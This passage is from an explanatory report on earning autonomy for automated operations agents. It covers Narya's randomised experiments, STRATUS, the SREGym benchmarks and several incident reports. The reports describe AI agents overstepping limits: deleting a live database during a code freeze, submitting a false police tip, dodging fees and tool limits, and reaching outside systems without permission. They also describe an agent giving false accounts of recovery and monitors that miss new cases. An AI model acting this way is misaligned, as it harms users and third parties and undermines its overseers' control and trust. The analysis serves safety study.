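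Unlike a count of clean runs, such a limit reflects how much harm each mistake does. A mistaken database restart that closes the shop for three minutes causes 30,000 failed requests, more than the program's whole share, while a mistaken web server restart causes about 50. But an error budget doesn't count near misses or any harm that the target doesn't measure, such as lost data.

### Narya: acting before a failure

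Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, rents out virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical host. When a host fails, every virtual machine on it goes down. Levy, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions*, describe a host running 16 virtual machines. Software had given the host a 70% chance of failing soon, but nobody acted on the warning, and Azure placed another virtual machine there. The host crashed 31 hours later, and recreating all 17 virtual machines elsewhere took 74 minutes.

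Microsoft built Narya to predict host failures and act on the warnings. It uses 51 rules written by engineers and a machine-learning model that looks up to seven days ahead. About 79% of its warnings were right, and it predicted about half of the failures. The model's median warning came 2.4 days before the failure. Because about a fifth of the warnings were wrong, Narya's responses had to do little harm to healthy hosts.

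People defined the plans in advance, and Narya chose between them.

| Plan | What happens to the host |
|---|---|
| Block, move and repair | It gets no new virtual machines, the existing ones move to other hosts, and it goes for diagnosis |
| Block and soft reboot | It gets no new virtual machines and reloads its operating system while preserving the existing ones |
| Block, move and return | It gets no new virtual machines, the existing ones move where possible, and it reopens after a set period |
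| Avoid and return | New virtual machines go elsewhere if there is room, and it returns to normal after a set period |
| No action | It carries on as before, for comparison |

Microsoft previously used the first plan for every warning, so its engineers couldn't tell whether another plan would have worked better.

Narya tried them on live hosts. When a prediction rule flagged a host, Narya assigned it to one of the plans being compared and then counted how many times its virtual machines were interrupted. The assignment was effectively random. Levy and colleagues took several precautions to keep the comparison fair:

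- A host that Narya flagged repeatedly stayed on the same plan throughout an experiment, since the effects of two plans on one host would be hard to separate.
- Counting began when Narya chose the plan, not when it carried the plan out. Otherwise, a slow plan would have escaped blame for failures that happened while it was waiting.
- The count included interruptions on the hosts that received the moved virtual machines.

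Once a statistical test showed that one plan caused fewer interruptions, Narya used it for every host with that kind of warning. If interruptions later rose significantly, a new experiment began. The experiments that reached a result took between 12 and 140 days, with a median of about a month.

Levy and colleagues also used a multi-armed bandit, a method that gradually sends more hosts to whichever plan is doing better. They had it keep trying the other plans on 5% to 10% of hosts in case conditions changed. They estimate that using it for the experiments of February and March 2020 would have reduced interruptions by 14.4% compared with fixed groups.

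### What the experiments found

Levy and colleagues ran nine experiments on different kinds of warning. Narya had been running for 15 months when they published. They estimate that in one month, March 2020, it reduced interruptions by 26% compared with the old policy. Choosing the best plan every time would have reduced them by 35%. During 2020 the monthly reduction was mostly between 20% and 40%. These percentages cover only interruptions caused by the hardware faults that Narya was built to handle, not all interruptions on Azure.

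The results of individual experiments repeatedly surprised the engineers. One warning was for a disk controller error, after which 85% of hosts failed within a week. At first, moving the virtual machines off these hosts was little better than doing nothing, because many hosts failed before the machines could be moved. The engineers had expected a clear improvement, but a significant benefit took months to appear. They then tried soft reboots, which had worked in a few offline tests. Narya attempted them on 51 hosts, and every attempt failed.

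For another warning, about slow storage, doing nothing looked slightly better until late March 2020, when blocking and moving became consistently better. Levy and colleagues don't know what had changed. If they had stopped testing in February, they would have kept doing nothing after it became the worse choice.

Microsoft has since built a larger system, AFPD, on the same foundations. It began operating in 2024, and Microsoft's *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* credits it with a further reduction in reboots of more than 36%.

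### Why narrow authority produced strong evidence

Because Narya had so few plans, hundreds or thousands of hosts could receive each one. An agent that writes a new series of commands for every incident never repeats the same series exactly, so its successes and failures are harder to add up. The outcomes of Narya's plans were also easy to measure, since Azure already recorded every interruption automatically.

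Differences between plans were easier to detect because the test hosts were likely to fail. If flagged hosts average 2 interruptions under one plan and 1.5 under another, and the interruptions are independent, about 110 hosts in each group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If Microsoft had tested the same plans on ordinary hosts with a hundredth as many interruptions, it would have needed about 11,000 in each group. Real experiments need more hosts than this because one crash interrupts many virtual machines at once.

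Random assignment also meant that no engineer decided which cases Narya would handle, so its record avoids the reviewer's influence that affects a record of approved actions. Narya's results can be compared directly with doing nothing, whereas Waymo's can only be compared with an estimated benchmark.

The drawback was that some customers got the worse plan during each experiment. That is easier to accept when the worst likely outcome is a reboot than when the experiment randomly compares ways to restart a hospital's database, which few people would agree to.

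Engineers still had to monitor support requests as well, because Narya's measure of harm left out some things that customers cared about. Outdated prediction rules sometimes flagged many healthy hosts at once, and Narya limited how many hosts it would act on so that a bad rule could not take too much capacity out of service.

### An audit of 22 systems

Narya chose its actions from a list and did not use a language model. Language models can read logs, form theories and write commands, so they could in principle handle incidents that nobody foresaw. Zhao and colleagues examined 22 systems built on language models, most of them for diagnosis, and rated each by the authority it exercised in its developers' tests, not what the developers hoped it would do later.

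| Level | What the system did in testing | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Gave advice | 14 |
| L2 | Chose which data to examine but changed nothing | 6 |
| L3 | Carried out actions that a person had approved | 0 |
| L4 | Acted alone within fixed limits | 2 |

A level below these, L0, covers conventional software that only scores or ranks data. Zhao and colleagues separately graded the evidence for each system.

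| Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|
| E0 | A design that nobody has tested |
| E1 | Results on a benchmark, such as artificial faults |
| E2 | Results on records of real incidents, after the event |
| E3 | Use in a live deployment, a user study or shadow mode, in which a system works on live cases but its decisions have no effect |
| E4 | A controlled comparison on a live service that measures recovery and harm |

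None of the 22 systems had E4 evidence. Zhao and colleagues found only one E4 result in all the literature they reviewed, Narya's.

The two systems that acted alone were Nissist and STRATUS. Nissist follows troubleshooting guides and hands over to an engineer when it reaches a step it has no tool for. Its developers tested it with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, so its evidence is graded E3. SCELM, an advisory system with an eleven-month operating record, is also graded E3, so the grade covers a wide range of evidence. STRATUS has only benchmark results.

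The L3 row is empty because none of the 22 evaluations tested that stage, which is where the shop had its approve button. Engineers' decisions there would be the obvious evidence for letting a system act alone. Companies may well be using approve buttons without publishing the results. The audit covers published research found by August 2026 and excludes marketing claims.

Advisory systems can also seem better than they are if researchers score only the final answer. On the best-known measure in one benchmark described in the survey, models named the faulty service 76% of the time. They gave a verifiable path from cause to symptom 61.5% of the time and found the complete set of causes only 20.7% of the time. An engineer who restarts the named service may end the symptoms without fixing the other causes.

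### STRATUS and its guarantee

STRATUS has separate agents for detecting, diagnosing and mitigating failures, and another for undoing changes. Only the last two can change anything. Its designers wanted to guarantee that STRATUS would never leave a service worse off than it found it, so they gave each state of the service a severity score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

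The weights are positive numbers, and a complete crash counts as infinite severity. STRATUS then makes every repair as a transaction:

1. Record the current state and its severity.
2. Run a planned series of up to 20 commands.
3. Measure the severity again.
4. Keep the changes if the severity is the same or lower. Otherwise, undo them all.

In one of Chen and colleagues' illustrations, an upgrade takes some capacity out of service, so severity rises from 15 to 22 before falling to 11, and STRATUS keeps the change. In another, the new software is faulty and severity climbs to 30, so STRATUS restores the old state, returning severity to 15. The proof is that each transaction ends with severity no higher than when it began, so no series of transactions can end above the starting severity.

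The proof needs three assumptions: only one agent changes the service at a time, undoing a change restores the earlier state exactly, and no transaction exceeds its length limit. The second is the hardest to meet. STRATUS refuses commands it cannot reverse, or replaces them with reversible ones, for example by moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues concede that perfect undo is difficult when a command affects an application's own data or an outside system. If a restart causes the shop to charge a customer twice, restoring the server's settings won't refund the customer.

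The guarantee also applies only between transactions. Chen and colleagues describe the severity during a transaction as hidden because the other agents don't see it, but customers would experience the rise to 30. The score can miss harm too, since a repair that silences two alerts but loses fifty orders would count as an improvement if no alert covers lost orders. The lock that keeps STRATUS's agents from interfering with each other would not stop an engineer, or a surge of customers, from changing the service halfway through a repair.

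Undoing failed repairs greatly improved STRATUS's results on AIOpsLab, a benchmark with live applications and artificial faults. Using GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 mitigation problems when it could undo a failed repair and try again. When Chen and colleagues allowed it only one attempt, it solved 2. When it could retry but not undo, it solved 3, since each new attempt began in whatever state the last one had left. The sample is small, but the difference is large enough to suggest that rollback helps agents find repairs and also limits the damage they do.

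STRATUS's results on a second benchmark, ITBench, are weaker evidence of its ability to repair faults. It solved eight problems by restarting components one at a time, which worked because the benchmark's artificial faults disappeared after a restart. Restarting would not fix a wrong setting or a failing disk.

### Scores on live benchmarks

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on STRATUS, built a harder test called *SREGym*, with 90 problems in running applications. An agent first submits a diagnosis and then tries to repair the service. In some runs the researchers added distractions, such as brief network delays unrelated to the real fault. The table gives success rates without distractions and then with them.

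| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful mitigation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% → 62.6% | 75.6% → 76.3% | 60.7% → 53.7% |
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% → 51.5% | 78.5% → 61.1% | 54.8% → 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% → 59.3% | 63.7% → 61.9% | 53.3% → 45.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% → 38.1% | 40.4% → 41.9% | 27.4% → 26.7% |

These models date from early 2026 or before. Newer ones would probably score higher, but they may still make the same kinds of errors. Without distractions, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 repaired the service in 78.5% of runs, but it both diagnosed the fault correctly and repaired the service in only 54.8%. About three in ten of its successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. Sometimes the agent corrected itself along the way, and sometimes it applied a familiar remedy that happened to work. A company that logs only whether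 the service recovered would give the agent full credit in both cases.

Agents did much worse on 13 problems with kinds of failure that earlier benchmarks lacked. Without distractions, Claude Code got both parts right in 61% of runs on problems taken from older benchmarks, but in 28% on the new ones. Codex fell from 58% to 15%, and STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 from 64% to 18%. With distractions, Claude Code's score on the new problems rose to 49%, but figures from 13 problems with three runs each can be erratic.

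One of the new problems simulated a disk that occasionally failed to read data. STRATUS and Claude Code each blamed the application in all three of their runs and never proposed checking the disk. Narya, which had far less general ability, routinely used disk health readings.

Other new problems involved metastable failures, in which a service stays overloaded after the trigger has gone. In one, the application waits only 50 milliseconds for a reply and then retries up to 30 times. A brief shortage of processing power makes requests time out together, and the retries keep the service overloaded after the shortage ends. No agent identified both the trigger and the underlying constraint. Such failures also expose a gap in STRATUS's guarantee, because if one of its repairs set off excessive retries, restoring the previous settings might not stop them.

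Agents also struggle with recorded incidents. On ITBench-AA, which tests diagnosis from snapshots of incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported, at 47%. Longer investigations did not always score higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per task and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored about 46%. According to Hugging Face, an agent loses marks if it names the true cause but adds symptoms or other mechanisms to its list. This rule makes sense if software will act on the list, because each wrong entry could lead to a needless repair.

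### Earned autonomy on Azure's network

A Microsoft network system has the kind of promotion scheme the shop would want. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that handle failures of routers, switches and other network equipment in a production cloud. One agent classifies the incident, a second plans the repair, a third carries it out and a fourth checks the result. If the check fails, the system rolls the repair back. The system also estimates how much of the service each action could harm (its "blast radius") and sends the actions with the largest estimates to a person.

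The system has five levels of autonomy.

| Level | Name | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Advisory | The agent suggests an action and a person carries it out |
| 1 | Supervised | The agent acts after a person approves |
| 2 | Monitored | The agent acts alone and a person reviews the action later |
| 3 | Autonomous | The agent acts without human involvement in approved categories of incident |
| 4 | Self-improving | The agent can also revise its own procedures |

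To move up a level of authority, an agent has to do well on five measures for a minimum period: its success rate, how quickly it resolves incidents, how often it acts wrongly or needlessly, how often the system rolls its actions back, and how often people override it. If it fails too often in one category of incident, it automatically loses authority in that category. A general rise in failures can return the whole system to only giving advice. Frequent overrides lead to a review and possibly a demotion.

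Malik reports that the agents resolve over 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without human help. They take needless action in fewer than 5% of cases, and none of those actions visibly affected customers. Resolution times for the incidents they handle have fallen from hours to minutes.

These results are impressive if they hold up, but Malik doesn't give the thresholds for promotion, the length of the minimum period or the number of incidents. Without the number of incidents, the safety claim is hard to interpret. By the zero-failure bound, 300 needless actions without visible harm would show only that fewer than about 1% of such actions cause visible harm, while 300,000 would lower that limit to about 0.001%.

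There was no control group either. Agents pass an incident to a person when they are unsure or the case looks unfamiliar, so people probably get the harder incidents even within a category. That could explain some of the improvement in resolution time. This is E3 evidence on the survey's scale because the system runs in production, but nobody has published a controlled comparison of outcomes.

### Measures that change with the level

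Two of Malik's measures change their meaning as an agent is promoted. At level 1 a person approves every action, so the share of incidents resolved without human intervention is hard to define. At level 3 nobody reviews individual actions, so the override rate will fall even if the agent has not improved. At any level, a low rollback rate could mean that the repairs are good or that the checking agent rarely notices bad ones.

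Demotion by category is a good idea because an agent may handle failed switches well and overloaded routers badly. It also responds to the failure rate itself, so it could catch the slow declines that TRAP misses. But a fixed threshold works badly when some categories are much busier than others. Suppose an agent loses authority in any category where more than 20% of the week's repairs fail. In a category with two incidents a week, a single failure is enough, and this would happen in about five weeks of the year even if the true failure rate were 5%. In a category with 200 incidents a week, the agent would keep its authority even if its failure rate tripled from 5% to 15%, causing 20 extra failures every week.

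A Level 4 agent rewrites its procedures, so it is no longer quite the system that produced its track record. Microsoft could treat each revision as a new procedure that starts at a lower level, but Malik doesn't say whether it does.

### Testing a promotion rule

Zhao and colleagues propose giving a system more authority in stages. It would first work on past incidents, then on live ones in shadow mode, then with approval for each action. It would act alone only after repeated success in shadow mode and canaries, and would return to shadow mode if its tools, data or working conditions changed significantly. This advice is sensible and draws on many studies, but it is only a proposal. The rules that have been used on live services differ in what they promote and in how well they have been tested.

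| Scheme | What earns promotion | What reverses it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narya | A plan causes significantly fewer interruptions than the others | A later rise in interruptions, which starts a new experiment | Randomised comparison on live hosts |
| Azure network agents | Good results on five measures over a minimum period | Too many failures in a category or overall | Production use without a control group |
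| The survey's path | Repeated success in shadow mode and canaries | A significant change in tools, data or conditions | Proposal only |

Narya's rule has by far the best evidence, but it applies to plans. A plan that did well was extended from part of the flagged hosts to all of them, while Narya itself stayed under a limit on its authority. Its experiments show that software can learn which permitted action to use, but not that a good record with one kind of action justifies permission for another.

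The same method could test the step from requiring approval to letting the system act alone. The shop could randomly choose whether each proposed restart goes to an engineer or takes effect immediately, then compare how many instances end up worse off in each group to measure how much the engineers' review helps. It would need about 2,300 restarts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in bad outcomes from 1% to 2%. At 100 restarts a week, that would take nearly a year, and the developers would probably have changed the software by then. A cloud provider with 10,000 similar repairs a week could finish in about half a week.

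## Incident reports: when authority exceeded the evidence

Few operators publish experiments like Narya's, so most of what outsiders know about automation on live services comes from reports that companies and journalists write after something goes wrong. A good report covers what the system was permitted to do, what evidence supported that permission, what failed, and what the operator changed afterwards.

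An incident can involve more than one kind of failure. In a reliability failure, the system does its assigned task badly, as when the shop's restart program kills a healthy instance. In a permission failure, the system can do something nobody meant to allow, such as deleting databases from an account meant only to restart web servers. In a detection failure, harm continues because nobody notices it, perhaps because the only trace is in a log that no one reads. A count of clean runs measures only reliability, so five hundred good restarts are no evidence about what else the account can do.

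### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is Amazon's cloud computing business. Late on 19 October 2025, applications lost contact with its DynamoDB database service in the Northern Virginia region. The disruption spread to other services and lasted until the next afternoon. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the software that manages DynamoDB's network addresses.

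To connect to DynamoDB, a program looks up the service's name in the domain name system (DNS) and gets the addresses of machines that can take the request. AWS adds and removes these machines constantly, so it automated the updates. One component, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan that lists the machines and how much traffic each should get. Three copies of another component, the Enactor, publish the plans without waiting for a person. The copies work independently so that if one fails, the others can continue.

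That night two Enactors, here called A and B, interfered with each other:

1. A checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied. It then met unusual delays and had to keep retrying its updates.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. B published one of the newest plans everywhere and began deleting plans that were much older.
4. A, still relying on its earlier check, replaced B's plan with its own outdated one at DynamoDB's main address for the region.
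5. B's clean-up deleted A's outdated plan, which was now the one in use.

DynamoDB's name now led to no machines. The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair it by hand. They found the source of the problem within 50 minutes and restored all the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes.

AWS does not say how many updates the automation had made before that night, but this fault could have stayed hidden through a very long run of successful updates. It occurred only if one Enactor was unusually slow and another started its clean-up at almost the same moment as the slow one published its plan. If this happened once in ten million updates, the automation would have about a 90% chance of completing a million updates without a failure. Updates normally finish quickly, so an Enactor's check would nearly always still be correct when the Enactor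 acted on it, and the routine successes were therefore evidence only about fast updates.

Near misses were probably easy to overlook. If an old plan replaces a newer one and no clean-up deletes the old plan, the next plan corrects the mistake. Customers may never notice, and a log that counts only outages would record a success.

A failure rate of one in ten million would be excellent for most tasks, and people could hardly maintain hundreds of thousands of DNS records by hand. The mistake was to let one rare failure remove every address. The clean-up could have skipped any plan that was in use, or each Enactor could have repeated its check as part of publishing the plan, as Shajari's checkpoint does with outdated trading orders. Either limit would have prevented the outage, however slow A was.

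### How AWS withdrew authority

The disruption continued after AWS restored the addresses. AWS also rents out virtual machines, and the software that manages the physical servers behind them had lost contact with many of those servers. When DynamoDB came back, this software tried to reconnect to so many servers at once that its attempts expired before they finished, and new attempts joined the queue. It stayed overloaded after the trigger was gone, like the metastable failures in SREGym. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the management machines, and by 5:28 a.m. the software was managing all the servers again.

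Next, an automated health checker made the same kind of mistake as the shop's monitor with the slow release. New virtual machines were entering service before their network settings reached them, so healthy equipment failed its checks. An automatic failover, which moves traffic away from equipment that seems to have failed, then took working capacity out of service. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and engineers switched off the failover at 9:36.

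AWS's engineers switched the failover back on at 2:09 that afternoon, soon after the virtual machine service had recovered. In Shajari's terms, the failover's record was valid but temporarily not applicable, so AWS only had to wait for normal conditions to return. The engineers took 2 hours and 44 minutes to make by hand the adjustment that Shajari's software makes automatically.

AWS restricted the DNS automation more severely. It disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide, although the fault had struck in only one region. As with Cruise's driverless taxis, the same software was running elsewhere. AWS said it would fix the fault and add protections against incorrect plans before turning them back on. It also planned to cap the capacity that a single load balancer, which distributes traffic between machines, can remove when health checks fail, however good the health checker's record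 becomes.

### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software for its customers. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was using it in what NDTV describes as a 12-day coding experiment. During a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change, the agent deleted his production database, which held live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and wrote that it "should never be possible".

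Lemkin's instructions required the agent to show all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025). As written, that is about level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. But the agent also had access to change the live database, and only the instructions restricted its use of that access. Lemkin had used the agent for at most twelve days, and good code during that time would have been weak evidence about how it would treat live data.

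The agent then made recovery harder by giving Lemkin false information. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that it had called a rollback impossible, and later that the rollback had worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover. The false information also reached a public database of AI incidents, where OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) includes AI-generated text that calls the data loss permanent.

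In other messages, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". Journalists repeated this widely, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour without access to the cause. This agent had also been wrong about the rollback, a much simpler matter.

Fortune (2025) reported that Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, improving its rollback system and developing a planning-only mode. In that mode, users can discuss changes with the agent, but it cannot make them. Separate databases protect live data even if the agent ignores its instructions as often as before. Masad also promised a refund and a postmortem.

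### The dispute over Kiro

In December 2025 an AWS service failed after an engineer used Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. Amazon blames user error, saying the engineer had a misconfigured role whose access permissions were too broad. It says the failure affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers inquired about it. It also argues that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem.

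The Financial Times, citing four unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's report that Kiro chose to delete and recreate the system, and that AWS's AI tools had an operator's permissions with no mandatory peer review. The Stack reports that a senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

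The employee said there were two outages. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but The Decoder also reports that Amazon said the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Both statements could be true if something went wrong outside AWS.

The two explanations of the December event are compatible, because the outage required both permissions that allowed the deletion and a tool that attempted it. Suppose one role in 100 is too broad, and an agent wrongly tries to delete something in one task in 1,000. If these are independent, one task in 100,000 causes an outage, and halving either figure halves the risk. Amazon is right that narrower permissions would have prevented the outage, but the choice of tool may also have mattered, because a careful engineer with the same permissions might have chosen a smaller repair.

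Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. But if engineers let the agent work without intervention, it was in practice operating at about level 7. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites, some during tests and others during staff's own work. Models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

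In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). They did not prohibit submitting forms. On 18 July 2026, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted an invented tip. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

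Whoever wrote those instructions had to think of every harmful action in advance. Zhang and Zhang's ceiling instead lists what an agent may do and excludes everything else. A test that allowed only reading and clicking links would have excluded the police form even if no one had thought of it, but it would also have tested much less.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say they learned of it on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), but Anthropic says it was 8 October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Their spam filter had stopped the tip but could not identify it as written by an AI model.

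Anthropic attributes most of the reported behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. This would improve an agent's record of completed tasks. Suppose two equally skilled agents each meet a restriction in 5% of their tasks. The agent that stops can complete at most 95%, while the one that ignores restrictions may complete them all. A company that promotes whichever agent finishes more work will promote the wrong one. In one case, a model helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. That analysis could easily have appeared as a success in a log of finished work.

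In August, after earlier incidents, Anthropic had described a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment or use unexpected internet access (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*). That classifier probably would not have stopped the false tip, because this model was supposed to be on the internet. By October, Anthropic had built tools that blocked all of the reported cases in its tests. Blocking known cases is easier than catching new ones, so this result is limited evidence that the tools would stop the next incident.

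Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Restoring that authority therefore depends on better detection, not on a longer run of successful tests. This condition is appropriate because the most serious problem with the false tip was probably that it went unnoticed for ten weeks.

### A test with every run counted

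Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published later in October, covers a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards against cyber misuse that Anthropic adds to its general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. The other reports don't include a comparable figure.

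That is 21% of runs, or between about 11% and 35% allowing for chance. The figure comes from a hacking exercise without the usual safeguards, and an agent that restarts web servers would probably behave very differently. But it is high enough to show that AISI could not rely on the model to stay within the exercise. AISI no longer enables internet access by default.

### What a better record would have prevented

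| Incident | Reliability | Permission | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS outage | An old plan replaced a newer one | The clean-up could delete a plan in use | Engineers found the source in 50 minutes |
| Replit deletion | The agent changed data during a freeze | The agent could reach live data | The agent wrongly ruled out recovery |
| Kiro disruption | The tool reportedly chose to delete and rebuild | The engineer's role was too broad | No failure reported |
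| False police tip | The model invented a tip | Its instructions allowed form submissions | Nobody noticed for 72 days |

If the operators had demanded more clean runs first, they would have addressed only reliability, and not always successfully. AWS's automation would probably have passed any realistic test. The coding agents might have failed a longer test, but only if it included situations where deletion was both possible and wrong.

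Permission failures need a different kind of test. The shop could use the restart program's account to try to delete a copy of a database. A single successful attempt would prove that the permissions are too broad. Similarly, a single incident proves that the agent had a permission, but it is weak evidence of how often the agent will misuse it.

The shop can measure detection by how long its staff take to notice a mistake. Suppose the restart program handles 100 restarts a day and one in 1,000 goes wrong, so about seven go wrong over 72 days. Halving the failure rate would prevent three or four of these failures, while an engineer who noticed the first one within a day and fixed its cause would prevent about six.

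### What case reports cannot show

An incident report usually covers one bad run and leaves out the uneventful ones. Lemkin's experience is consistent with Replit's agent deleting a database in one of every thousand projects or one of every ten million. The lack of a total also weakens Amazon's statement that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools. Suppose engineers make 20 serious mistakes in 100,000 changes, while agents make two in 5,000. The agents cause a tenth as many incidents but fail at twice the rate.

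A very large number of runs can also mislead. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, but 98% of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so in those the model probably could not have reached an outside system. In AISI's test, where the model had both the opportunity and a hacking task, the rate of unsanctioned actions was about one in five.

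The scan may also have missed cases. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four incidents but overlooked the set of transcripts containing the fourth. The larger search found all four again, but by the zero-failure bound, four successes out of four rule out only a miss rate above 53%.

Which incidents become public also depends on who discloses them. AWS commits to publishing a summary when an event has broad and significant customer impact, and the Kiro disruption did not have that. AWS's internal report on Kiro stayed private, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, and the public learned of the event because employees spoke to a newspaper. The Replit deletion became known because the customer posted about it. Anthropic searched for its own cases and disclosed them, so it has a longer public list of failures than companies that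 have not looked. Ranking companies by their number of published incidents would penalise the ones that search hardest for failures.
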